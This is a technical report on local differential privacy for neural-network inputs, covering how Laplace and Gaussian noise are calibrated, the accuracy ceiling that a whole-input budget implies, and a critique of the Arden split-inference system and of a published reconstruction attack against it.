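# Local differential privacy for neural-network inputs: how the noise is set, what it guarantees, and what reconstruction attacks recover

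## What local differential privacy promises for one input, and how the noise is set

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a mathematical guarantee for data that people randomise on their own devices before sending it to anyone. The device runs the data through a randomised procedure, called a mechanism, and sends only the output. The mechanism satisfies LDP if any given output would have been almost as likely had the person's data been entirely different. A number ε, the privacy budget, limits how much these probabilities can differ. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.

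LDP is a variant of differential privacy, which was defined in 2006 for databases. In the older, central version, a trusted organisation holds everyone's raw records and adds noise to the statistics it publishes. LDP removes the trusted organisation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the central version compares two databases that differ in one record, while the local version compares two values that one person might hold. Apple, Google and Microsoft have built LDP into products, mainly to gather usage statistics such as which emoji people type.

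Another use is with neural networks that run on someone else's server. A user who wants a photo classified or a sentence processed adds noise on the phone and uploads the noisy version. In split inference, the phone also runs the model's first few layers and uploads the features, which are the numbers those layers compute. The server returns a prediction, but its operator may also try to work out what the original photo was, which is called a reconstruction attack. Published guarantees and attacks on such systems often seem to disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because ε alone doesn't specify whether the guarantee covers replacing the whole photo or changing only one pixel.

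### Randomised response

The oldest LDP mechanism is a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* (1965) to get truthful answers to questions people prefer to dodge. Each respondent belongs to group A or group B and is given a spinner that lands on A with probability p and on B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and reports only whether it landed on their own group. A "yes" can come from a member of either group, and the interviewer cannot tell which.

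Two coins do the same job as a spinner with p = 3/4. The respondent flips the first coin and, on tails, answers truthfully. On heads the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone with the embarrassing property therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone without it says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for "no". Writing the ratio as e^ε gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (A survey by Qin and Qiu (2024), *Local Privacy-preserving Mechanisms and Applications in Machine Learning*, gives ln 2 for a user who answers truthfully or at random with equal probability. That is the two-coin design, and the correct value is ln 3.)

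Suppose 1,000 people answer and 400 say "yes". If a fraction π of them has the property, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + π/2, so the estimate of π is 30%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. But a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent has the property from 30% to 56%, no matter how many other people answer.

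Because of the noise, the surveyor needs more respondents to reach the same precision. Warner calculated that at p = 3/4, with half the population in group A, about 400 respondents give the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. At p = 1/2, the answers carry no information.

### The definitions

A mechanism M satisfies ε-LDP if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible messages,

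Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Swapping one input for another changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at ε = 8. This bound holds for every pair of inputs, regardless of how plausible they are.

The (ε, δ) version tolerates a small failure probability δ:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ has to be very small, because a mechanism that sends the raw photo with probability δ, and a blank message the rest of the time, satisfies this condition with ε = 0. With δ = 10^-5 and a million users, it would send about ten raw photos.

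The (ε, δ) condition must hold for every set S of messages. Wang and colleagues, and Qin and Qiu, both write it for each single message instead, which is too weak. Suppose a mechanism sends the true photo together with a random serial number between one and a million. Each message has a probability of at most one in a million, which is below δ = 10^-5, so the per-message condition holds even at ε = 0, although the server always receives the photo. The condition over sets rules this mechanism out, because the set of all messages that contain that photo has probability 1 under one input and 0 under any other.

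Distance-based LDP lets protection fade as inputs grow further apart. For some distance d between inputs, it requires

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Metric differential privacy makes similar inputs hard to tell apart but may leave very different ones easy to distinguish. The idea came from location data, where a person may want to hide their street but not mind revealing their city. Here ε is a rate per unit of distance, so interpreting its value requires knowing the distance measure d. Multiplying ε by the largest possible distance between two inputs gives the whole-input ε, the budget that applies when the entire input may change.

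What follows relies mainly on two properties of LDP. The first is post-processing. If M satisfies ε-LDP, then so does f(M(x)) for any function f that does not use x again. The server therefore cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the message, even with a denoising network. The user can also process the message safely, for instance by truncating noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before sending them. If a denoiser recovers photos that a small whole-input ε should have hidden, there is a mistake in the proof or in the code.

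By composition, if M₁ satisfies ε₁-LDP and M₂ satisfies ε₂-LDP, with independent noise, then sending both M₁(x) and M₂(x) satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂)-LDP. If a user uploads the same photo ten times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the ten uploads together satisfy 10-LDP.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

For numerical data, the usual mechanism adds random noise to each number. The scale of the noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the largest change in the message, before noise is added, when one input replaces another. Zheng (2025) points out in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* that when the device adds noise to the input itself, the sensitivity is the diameter of the input space. When the device adds noise to features, the sensitivity is the largest distance between the features of any two inputs.

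The Laplace distribution with scale b has density exp(−|t|/b)/(2b). Suppose the device adds an independent draw to each coordinate of x, and compare how likely a given message z is under x and under x′. The ratio of the two densities is a product over coordinates of exp((|zᵢ − x′ᵢ| − |zᵢ − xᵢ|)/b). By the triangle inequality each exponent is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/b. The whole ratio is therefore at most exp(‖x − x′‖₁/b), where ‖x − x′‖₁, the L1 distance, is the sum of the absolute differences. If Δ₁ is the largest L1 distance between two inputs, setting

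b = Δ₁/ε

keeps the ratio within e^ε, which is exactly ε-LDP.

Gaussian noise works with the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. For two inputs at L2 distance Δ₂, only the part of the noise along the line between them matters. If that part is t and the standard deviation is σ, the logarithm of the density ratio is (2tΔ₂ + Δ₂²)/(2σ²). This grows without limit as t grows, so Gaussian noise can never satisfy pure ε-LDP. It passes ε once t exceeds σ²ε/Δ₂ − Δ₂/2. Making σ large enough that this happens with probability at most δ leads to the standard formula

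σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The standard proof assumes that ε is below 1, so it does not cover the value the formula gives at ε = 8. Zheng extends the argument to larger ε, under a related definition that also allows a small failure probability.

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If any image may replace any other, no two images are farther apart than the all-black and all-white ones. They differ by 1 in every pixel, so the L1 diameter is 784 and the L2 diameter is √784 = 28. For ε = 8, the Laplace scale is 784/8 = 98. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, the Gaussian standard deviation is 28 × 4.84/0.5, or about 271.

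Both the Laplace and the Gaussian noise are too large for a classifier to use the image. Laplace noise of scale 98 has a standard deviation of 139, on pixels whose entire range is 1. Even the average over all 784 pixels has an error of about 5, so the server cannot reliably tell whether the picture was dark or bright. The Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise would be at the same ε, because Δ₂ grows with the square root of the number of pixels and Δ₁ grows in proportion to it. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace scale would be 1,568, a standard deviation of more than 2,200.

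### One pixel or the whole image

A designer can reduce the noise by sending fewer numbers or numbers with a smaller range. Adding noise to features, as the system Arden does, is meant to achieve this. The designer can also reduce the noise by shrinking the unit of protection, which is the part of the input that the guarantee allows to change. If only one pixel may change, the L1 sensitivity of the image falls from 784 to 1, and the Laplace scale at ε = 8 falls from 98 to 0.125. A paper that uses this smaller unit can still report ε = 8, even though the noised image is legible.

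Each pixel contributes a factor of up to e^ε, and these factors multiply. Two images can differ in all 784 pixels, so the ratio for the whole image can reach e^(784ε), which corresponds to a budget of 784ε. The last column of this table gives the whole-image ε for each amount of noise.

| What may change | L1 sensitivity | Laplace scale for ε = 8 | Whole-image ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 0.125 | 6,272 |
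| One row of 28 pixels | 28 | 3.5 | 224 |
| The whole image | 784 | 98 | 8 |

The pixel-level guarantee still holds, and it may sometimes be what a user wants. At ε = 1 per pixel, an attacker who sees one noisy pixel and must choose between black and white, each equally likely, is right at most 73% of the time. But the attacker also sees the other 783 pixels, and averaging all 784 cuts the noise from a standard deviation of 1.41 to 0.05, which makes it trivial to tell an all-black image from an all-white one. Real images are less extreme, but their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so averaging over a 5 × 5 patch recovers that patch's brightness to within about 0.28.

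The figure 784ε is a worst case. If an attacker is choosing only between images that differ in forty pixels, the budget between them is at most 40ε. Similarly, a budget of ε per word can become nε for a sentence of n words.

### The accuracy ceiling

A whole-input ε sets an upper bound on how often anyone can guess correctly about the input from the message. Suppose each input belongs to one of K equally likely classes, and a classifier sees only the message. Let p(k) be the probability that it answers k when the true class is k. Its accuracy A is the average of p(1), …, p(K).

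Now fix a true class j. By post-processing, the classifier's answer is itself the output of an ε-LDP mechanism, so on an input from class j it gives the wrong answer k with probability at least e^(−ε)·p(k). Its answers on class j have total probability 1, and therefore

p(j) + e^(−ε) · (sum of p(k) over all k other than j) ≤ 1.

There is one such inequality for each of the K classes. Adding them up, each p(k) appears once at full weight and K − 1 times at weight e^(−ε). The total is K·A·(1 + (K − 1)e^(−ε)) ≤ K, which rearranges to

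A ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1).

The derivation assumes nothing about the classifier, so this upper bound holds regardless of training or computing power. Under (ε, δ)-LDP, the same argument gives an upper bound that is higher by less than δ.

| Whole-input ε | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18.3% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 75% | 0.3% |

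The formula also gives a check on published results. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on ten balanced classes needs a whole-input ε of at least 4.4, and on 1,000 balanced classes it needs at least 9.1. If a paper reports 90% accuracy on ten balanced classes at ε = 0.7, then either its ε covers something smaller than the input or its privacy proof is wrong.

The same formula limits both a classifier's accuracy over K classes and an attacker's chance of picking the true input from K candidates. The two limits differ only in K. A service that needs to tell ten digits apart can therefore work at an ε that gives an attacker with a million equally likely candidates almost no chance of picking the true one. This is the best case for LDP at inference.

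Candidates are rarely equally likely, though. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives the version for an attacker whose prior, the probability assigned to a candidate before seeing the message, is q. After the message, that probability is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−εR) · (1 − q)/q),

where R is the largest distance between inputs in the distance-based definition, and R = 1 gives plain LDP. With q = 1/K this is the accuracy ceiling again. With q = 30% and ε = ln 3 it gives the 56% of the coin-flip survey. An attacker who was already 90% sure can reach 96% at ε = 1, and most of that certainty owes nothing to the message.

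The ceiling counts only exact hits. In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) study attackers that extract training data from a finished model. They note that under such a rule, guessing 50 for someone aged 49 fails just as guessing 40 does. Similarly, a reconstructed photo with one pixel slightly off counts as a miss, even though in practice privacy is completely lost. The remedy is to choose candidates worth telling apart, such as different people, in which case the number of candidates, K, may be small. Guo and colleagues also show that a larger ε is tolerable when there are more candidates, which is relevant to attackers with only partial knowledge.

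The other limit is that the ceiling may be far above what an attacker can achieve against a particular mechanism. K-ary randomised response does allow an attacker to reach it. This mechanism keeps the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise sends one of the other K − 1 values at random, so an attacker who takes the message as the true value attains the ceiling exactly. With Laplace noise on many pixels, attackers fall well short. For the 28 × 28 image with noise of scale 98, the ceiling for telling all-black from all-white is 99.97%, but the best possible test is right only about 56% of the time. A large whole-input ε therefore shows only that the theorem cannot rule out a successful attack.

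### Many users, one prediction

In a survey, the analyst wants a property of the crowd, and averaging the reports of n independent respondents reduces the noise by a factor of √n. A prediction concerns only one input. If the user sends that input n times, the privacy losses add up under composition. To stay within a total of ε, each copy gets a budget of ε/n and therefore n times as much Laplace noise. Averaging the copies reduces this noise only by a factor of √n, so the result is √n times noisier than a single message with the whole budget.

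The noise can be averaged only over redundancy within the input, such as neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. Both a classifier and an attacker can exploit this redundancy.

Zheng derives a lower bound on the probability that a classifier stays correct when the device adds noise to each number separately. In the simplest example, the input is a single number, 0.5, and the classifier gives the right answer anywhere within 0.3 of it. Laplace noise at ε = 2 stays within that range with probability 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. For d numbers, the bound is this probability raised to the d-th power. With ten numbers it is about 0.04%, even though the privacy budget for the whole input has grown to 20. Real classifiers do better because errors in different coordinates can cancel, and Zheng finds that theory and experiment agree best when the input has few dimensions. At the same ε = 2, a piecewise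 mechanism, which draws its output from a band around the true value with high probability and from elsewhere with low probability, lands within 0.3 of the true value 86% of the time.

LDP noise can enter machine learning at other points, where averaging helps more:

- Users can noise training examples before handing them over. Qin and Qiu survey simple classifiers and clustering methods that learn from such data. The server is after a pattern across many people, as in a survey, though they report that accuracy suffers when the data has many dimensions.
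- Users can noise gradients, the model updates that their devices compute from private data in federated learning, where the data never leaves the device. Each device first clips its gradient to a maximum length, which bounds the sensitivity, and the server then combines the noisy gradients of many devices. Even so, You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough*, describe a malicious server that alters the shared model and reconstructs the main content of users' training images from such gradients at ε = 10.

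This report covers noise added to inputs at inference, the setting with the least data over which to average out the noise. An ε from one setting is a poor guide to the privacy in another, because the budget covers a different unit, such as one gradient instead of one photo.

### The attacker, and how to score a reconstruction

The attacker throughout is the server, or anyone who has broken into it. It knows the mechanism and the value of ε, but not the random draws that the device made. It also has public data of the same kind as the user's input. For a face-recognition service, this means a large collection of other people's faces, and the attacker can add the same noise to them and train a network to remove it. These assumptions are realistic because the server's operator usually supplies the software that adds the noise. The LDP guarantee holds against this attacker by definition, whereas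 a defence that works only if the attacker doesn't know the method has no such guarantee.

Experiments on images mostly score the attacker by how closely the reconstruction resembles the original, with four common measures:

- MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and 0 means identical images.
- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 · log₁₀(peak²/MSE) in decibels, where peak is the largest possible pixel value. Higher is closer, and for pixels between 0 and 1 an MSE of 0.01 is 20 decibels.
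- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images, and 1 means identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the features that a pretrained image-recognition network computes for the two images, so lower means more alike.

None of these scores converts directly into ε, which limits how far a message can shift the odds between inputs and does not measure resemblance. A guess made without the message can also score well. An attacker who ignores the message and returns the average of a public face collection will get a fairly low MSE on centred portraits, so a reconstruction score means little unless it is compared with the score of that blind guess.

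## Arden: noise on image features, and the attack that tested it

Arden runs an image classifier partly on a phone and partly in the cloud. It adds noise to image features rather than pixels, because pixel noise strong enough to hide a whole photo would leave the classifier almost no usable information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) presented Arden in *Not Just Privacy* as, to the best of their knowledge, the first use of differential privacy at inference.

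The phone runs the first three layers of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photos in 100 classes. These layers stay frozen and are the same for every image task. The cloud runs the remaining layers, which the provider can retrain or replace without updating anyone's phone. On a Huawei handset, classifying 100 pictures this way took 3.3 seconds, including the upload and the reply. A mid-sized classifier running entirely on the phone took 7.4 seconds, and GoogLeNet, a larger one, took 36 seconds.

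### From photo to message

Arden's algorithm has five steps, all on the phone:

1. It sets a random fraction μ of the input's items (for a photo, its pixels) to zero. The user can also choose which items to delete.
2. It runs the photo through the local layers, up to the layer where the noise goes in.
3. It finds the largest absolute value among the features. If that value exceeds a bound B, the phone divides all the features by the same factor, so that the largest becomes exactly B. With B = 2, the features 4, −1 and 0.5 become 2, −0.5 and 0.25.
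4. It adds independent Laplace noise of scale B/σ to every feature. (Here a larger σ means less noise, the opposite of the Gaussian convention.)
5. It runs any local layers that remain and uploads the result.

The designers suggest taking the largest feature value from each training image and setting B to the median of those values. B then doesn't depend on the user's photo, so B itself reveals nothing about the photo.

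An ordinary classifier does badly on features this noisy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore retrain the cloud layers on public images that have gone through the same local layers and the same kind of noise. For each training image the cloud computes the classifier's loss J, the penalty for wrong answers that training reduces, on the clean features and on a noisy copy. Because no amount of training covers every possible noise draw, the cloud also computes J on the noisy copy after one more push, r, in the direction that hurts the classifier most. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noisy features, the push is

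r = η · g/‖g‖₂,

where η is its length. Training then minimises

λ · J(clean) + (1 − λ) · [J(noisy) + J(noisy + r)],

where λ sets how much the clean features count. The experiments used η = 5, with λ = 0.2 for the two digit collections and λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The table gives accuracies on three standard ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photos) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles). The last row gives the accuracy ceiling for ten classes at the stated ε.

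| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ε | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Laplace scale of the noise | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pixels deleted (μ) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Raw photo sent to the cloud, no noise | 98.21% | 93.24% | 87.42% |
| Split model, no noise | 97.44% | 91.18% | 83.18% |
| Split model, noise, no retraining | 50.17% | 40.93% | 32.73% |
| Arden (noise and retraining) | 98.16% | 90.02% | 79.52% |
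| Accuracy ceiling at the stated ε | 18.3% | 81.8% | 78.6% |

Retraining the cloud model recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to noise, but accuracy then peaks near the noise level used in training. When λ is 0.2 or 0.5, accuracy is unexpectedly low on features without noise, so a user who turns the noise off gets worse answers.

### What the stated ε covers

All three of Arden's accuracies are above the ceiling. The gap is very large on MNIST, where no classifier can reach 98.16% unless the whole-image ε is at least 6.2. Even the 50.17% reached without retraining requires an ε of at least 2.2. The SVHN result requires at least 4.4. SVHN's digits are not equally common, but its ceiling stays the same as long as every digit makes up at least 2% of the images. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy is less than one percentage point above the ceiling, which would not be convincing by itself. Together, the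 results mean that the stated ε must cover something smaller than the image, which the proof identifies.

Theorem 3.1 of *Not Just Privacy* states that the algorithm is ε-differentially private with

ε = ln[(1 − μ) · e^(2σ/Λ) + μ].

Λ measures how steeply the output of the local layers after the noise changes with their input. For the reported budgets, the noise is added at the last local layer, so Λ = 1.

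The term 2σ comes from the usual Laplace calculation. A number between −B and B can change by at most 2B, so noise of scale B/σ gives a budget of 2σ. The rest of the formula accounts for the probability μ that the phone deletes the changed pixel, in which case the change cannot affect the message. For MNIST, ε = 0.7 and μ = 10% imply 2σ = 0.75, so randomly deleting a tenth of the picture lowers the budget by only about 0.05. The reduction can never exceed −ln(1 − μ), which is about 0.1 here. If the user picks which pixels to delete, those pixels are perfectly hidden, but the formula no longer applies to the others because it relies on random deletion.

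The proof in Appendix A has a much more important gap. It derives the budget 2σ for a function that outputs a single number with absolute value at most B, then applies the result to the whole list of features. As with pixels, the budgets of the separate features add up, so for d features the L1 sensitivity is up to 2Bd and the budget is up to 2σd.

In *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*, Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Arden to attack it. In their copy, three layers turn a colour photo of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, into 32 × 32 × 64 features, so d = 65,536. The upload is about 21 times larger than the raw data, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues expected it to be smaller. Hoefler et al. (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, note that the data sent at the split can exceed the input in size. With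 this many features, Arden's noise guarantees a whole SVHN image an ε of 3.75 × 65,536, or about 246,000. The true whole-image ε therefore lies between 4.4, the lower bound from the accuracy, and 246,000, the upper bound from the sensitivity.

Arden's definition of privacy also compares only adjacent inputs, which differ in one item. The designers let the application define an item, and give the example of five consecutive words in a sentence. For a photo, the item would most naturally be one pixel, but the stated ε doesn't cover a change of one pixel either. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels, a common size, one pixel feeds into nine positions in each of the first layer's 96 channels, or 864 features. Clipping can spread the change to every number in the message, because if the pixel alters the largest feature, the phone divides all the features by a different factor.

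Each uploaded number satisfies the budget on its own, but the server sees all of them. On MNIST the noise has scale 5 and B is about 1.9, so the noise on any one feature is usually larger than the feature itself. If two candidate images produce features that typically differ by 5% of B, an attacker who must say which one the user sent is right 50.5% of the time from one feature. From 50,000 such features, the best possible test is right about 98% of the time. The classifier also reads the digit by combining many noisy features.

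A second flaw affects only noise at earlier layers, where Λ enters the formula. The proof approximates the later layers as linear, which assumes that the noise is much smaller than the features, and the MNIST setting violates that assumption. The proof then wrongly assumes that the final output is still bounded by B. For example, a layer that multiplied everything by ten would scale the signal and noise equally and leave privacy unchanged, but the formula would divide the exponent by ten. Λ should be removed from the formula because, by post-processing, layers that run after the noise cannot affect the guarantee.

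Later work also counts ε separately for each feature value. In *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024) study several clients who train one model jointly with a server. They add noise to each feature separately, citing Ryu and colleagues for the algorithm. With ε = 2 for each of five clients, they report about 73% accuracy on MNIST. If ε = 2 covered the whole image, accuracy could not exceed 45%. Their work on noise-aware retraining is still sound. When only one of the five clients adds noise, that client's accuracy drops to 66%, because the server trains on the clients in turn and becomes worse at handling noisy features while it trains on clean ones. To fix this, they also train the server on extra copies of the clean features with more noise added.

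### Ryu and colleagues' attack

Arden's designers ran one privacy test, in which they trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. At the MNIST noise level, it could hardly reconstruct anything. This is weak evidence of privacy, because the classifier could identify the digit from the noisy features 98% of the time. An attacker with the same ability could return an average picture of that digit, so an autoencoder that does worse has missed information in the features.

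Ryu and colleagues tested Arden's noise against the strongest reconstruction attack then available for split inference, published by He, Zhang and Lee in 2019. They added Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε to each feature, so their ε is also a budget per feature. Their general definition of sensitivity adds up the changes in all the features, but their algorithm uses the change in only one. They used 32 × 32 pixel images from SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 (which, like CIFAR-10, shows animals and vehicles) and ten classes of German traffic signs from GTSRB. The phone ran one, two or three layers, and ε ranged from 0.1 to 5,000.

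The attack is "white-box", meaning that the server knows the weights of the phone's layers. Write f for the local layers and z for the message. The attacker starts from an arbitrary image x, computes f(x), and changes the pixels step by step by gradient descent to reduce

‖f(x) − z‖² + λ · TV(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the received features. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images more than smooth ones. The weight of this penalty is λ.

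Ryu and colleagues saw nothing recognisable in the reconstructions with three local layers up to ε = 200 on SVHN and GTSRB, and up to ε = 500 on STL-10 and CIFAR-10. They reported average accuracy losses at these settings of 0.476% on SVHN, 2.066% on GTSRB, 5.021% on STL-10 and 12.454% on CIFAR-10, relative to accuracy without noise. Their detailed results give somewhat larger losses at the same settings, of about 0.9%, 3.0%, 5.5% and 14.0% respectively. They concluded that differential privacy is usable in split inference, especially when the images within each class look alike.

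The CIFAR-10 results show how much depends on the split point. Accuracy without noise was 82.9% with one local layer and 84.5% with three.

| ε per feature | Accuracy, 1 layer | MSE, 1 layer | SSIM, 1 layer | Accuracy, 3 layers | MSE, 3 layers | SSIM, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4% | 10,316 | 0.01 | 9.6% | 7,519 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 74.6% | 4,380 | 0.05 | 11.0% | 4,052 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 75.9% | 3,302 | 0.19 | 69.8% | 3,922 | 0.13 |
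| 500 | 75.8% | 2,347 | 0.33 | 69.6% | 3,690 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 1,354 | 0.49 | 72.1% | 3,242 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 76.1% | 551 | 0.70 | 71.6% | 1,735 | 0.50 |

The headline losses are averaged over all three splits, but the privacy thresholds come from the three-layer split, which is harder to invert than the one-layer split. At ε = 500 with one layer, the reconstructions reach an SSIM (similarity to the original) of 0.33, which the three-layer split reaches only at around ε = 2,000. A one-layer split doesn't need to run at ε = 500, though, because reducing ε to 10 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and cuts the SSIM to 0.05.

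Noise doesn't explain most of the CIFAR-10 loss, either. With three layers, raising ε from 200 to 5,000 cuts the noise by a factor of 25, but accuracy rises by less than two points and stays 13 points below that of the model without noise. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the clipping or the retraining, must account for the rest. That weakens the explanation based on variation within classes, which Ryu and colleagues support only with a visual ranking of the four datasets.

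Their fourth privacy measure, PSNR, stays near 27.9 decibels at almost every ε, and they conclude that it is a poor measure of privacy. The nearly constant values seem to come from a computation error. Their printed formula gives 8.0 decibels for an MSE of 10,316 and 20.7 for an MSE of 551, so PSNR should have risen steadily as the noise shrank.

### Why the attack failed

After two or three layers, the phone sends 65,536 features, so ε = 200 per feature gives a budget of 13.1 million for the whole message. After one layer it sends 98,304 features, and the budget is 19.7 million. Budgets this large give no meaningful guarantee, so any protection Ryu and colleagues observed did not come from the theorem. The noise can still protect the image in practice. With three layers and ε = 10 per feature, the whole-message budget is 655,360, but the retrained classifier gets only 11% on CIFAR-10, about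 the same as guessing. The budget is a worst case over all possible pairs of feature vectors, whereas most features are probably far smaller than the largest one, which sets the noise.

The attack may have failed because the message contained too little information or because the attacker used it badly, and there are good reasons to suspect the attacker. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so someone who ignores the message and returns a plain rectangle in the dataset's average colour gets an MSE of about 4,100 on the scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 0.1 the attack's MSE is 7,519 to 10,316, far worse than the rectangle's. Between ε = 10 and ε = 200 with three layers, it is around 4,000, which is no better than the rectangle's. A competent attacker would never do worse than the rectangle, because they could return the average colour whenever the message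 was useless.

The attack fits the noise because its objective doesn't account for it. It looks for an image whose features match z as closely as possible, but at high noise levels even the true image's features are far from z. Raising the weight on the smoothness term as the noise grows would fix this. The attack should also use the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance, because the noise is Laplace. For example, given many noisy copies of one number, minimizing the sum of absolute differences gives the median, while minimizing the squared distance gives the mean. Under Laplace noise, the median has half the variance of the mean.

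The attack, as Ryu and colleagues published it, also doesn't clip the candidate's features. Because B is the median of the largest features, the phone scales down the features of roughly half of all images, and for those images the attack compares scaled features with unscaled ones. An attacker who knows the mechanism, as the LDP threat model assumes, would scale the candidate's features the same way.

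The prior is the weakest part of the attack. Total variation expresses only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which is as true of a featureless blur as of a photo. It contains no information about what birds or house numbers look like. Attackers can get that information from public images, either by using a pretrained image generator, as in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), or by training an inverse network. An inverse network learns to turn features back into images from pairs of public images and their noisy features, so it also learns to allow for the noise. In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) note that the server can make as many training pairs as it likes, and that inverse networks outperform optimisation attacks on split inference for this reason. In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*,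 Yang et al. (2022) trained a system to restore sensitive information from defended features, and it defeated existing defences.

Evaluations still relied on weak attacks. *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022) tests another noise scheme with the same kind of optimisation attack and finds that the images become unrecognisable for ε between 10 and 30. Of its three similarity measures, the new scheme is better than the plain one on MSE (for ε between 10 and 50) and PSNR, but worse on SSIM. Stricter tests have since appeared, such as the one in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025), which trains the attacker with full access to the model and its training data.

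One way to estimate how much information a message at ε = 200 contains, without building an attack, is to ask how well the best possible test could tell two known candidate images apart. The noise scale at this setting is 1% of B. If the features of the two candidates typically differ by a ten-thousandth of B, 65,536 features are enough for the test to be right 90% of the time. An attacker with a shortlist, such as a folder of photos that the user may have sent, would therefore probably find the right one, even if gradient descent from a blank image produced nothing recognizable. Picking an image from a list is much easier than reconstructing it, and Ryu and colleagues tested only reconstruction.

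Their result still has some value. The attack does reconstruct images when the noise is tiny, so the code works, and the thresholds show that a server's operator needs more than an off-the-shelf method from 2019. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, propose the label "non-detection" for a working attack that stayed below its threshold under the conditions tested. Such a result puts no upper limit on what a better attack could recover. They found an example in their own records, from a language model that a client trained jointly with a server. Attacks on the data the client sent forward stayed below the threshold, but attacks that also used the gradients it sent back exceeded it decisively. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* makes a related point about attacks on gradients. Experiments alone cannot show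 whether an attack failed because the defence was good or because the attacker lacked computing power.

### Noise for the whole feature vector

To calibrate the noise correctly, the phone can bound the whole vector. It computes the L1 norm of the features (the sum of their absolute values) and shrinks the vector if the norm exceeds a limit C. Two such vectors differ by at most 2C in L1 norm, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2C/ε to every feature gives ε-LDP for the whole image. The Gaussian version limits the L2 norm instead. Arden's bound B on each feature also works, but the noise scale must then be 2Bd/ε, where d is the number of features. With 65,536 features and ε = 8, that is 16,384 times the largest value a feature can have.

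Clipping the whole vector avoids that absurdity, but long vectors are still a problem. Suppose two images have features as far apart as the clipping allows, with the difference spread evenly over d features. The best test for telling them apart from the noisy features separates them by about ε/√d standard deviations. At ε = 8 and d = 64, the separation is 1 and the test is right 69% of the time. At the same ε and d = 65,536, it is 0.03 and the test is right 50.6% of the time. A classifier using the noisy features can't distinguish the two images any more reliably than this test. Sending fewer features therefore helps a great deal, as long as they are the ones the task needs.

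Pham and colleagues work in this direction by shrinking the layer that the phone uploads, and find that adding noise in the later local layers gives the best balance between accuracy and leakage. Deng and colleagues remove information before adding any noise. Their system splits the photo into 8 × 8 blocks, converts each block into 64 frequency components and discards the ten strongest, which carry most of what a person would see. It then trains the local layers to drop whatever the task doesn't need, and adds Gaussian noise at the end. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 73.3% accuracy, against 62.7% without the frequency step, while the error of an inverse network stays almost the same at about 0.084. The same attacker's error is 0.249 when the message holds so little information that the classifier is guessing, so a good deal still leaks. The method also does not provide LDP. Deng and colleagues regard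 ordinary differential privacy as unsuitable for split inference because it requires any two inputs to be hard to distinguish, so they set the noise by a different measure of leakage.

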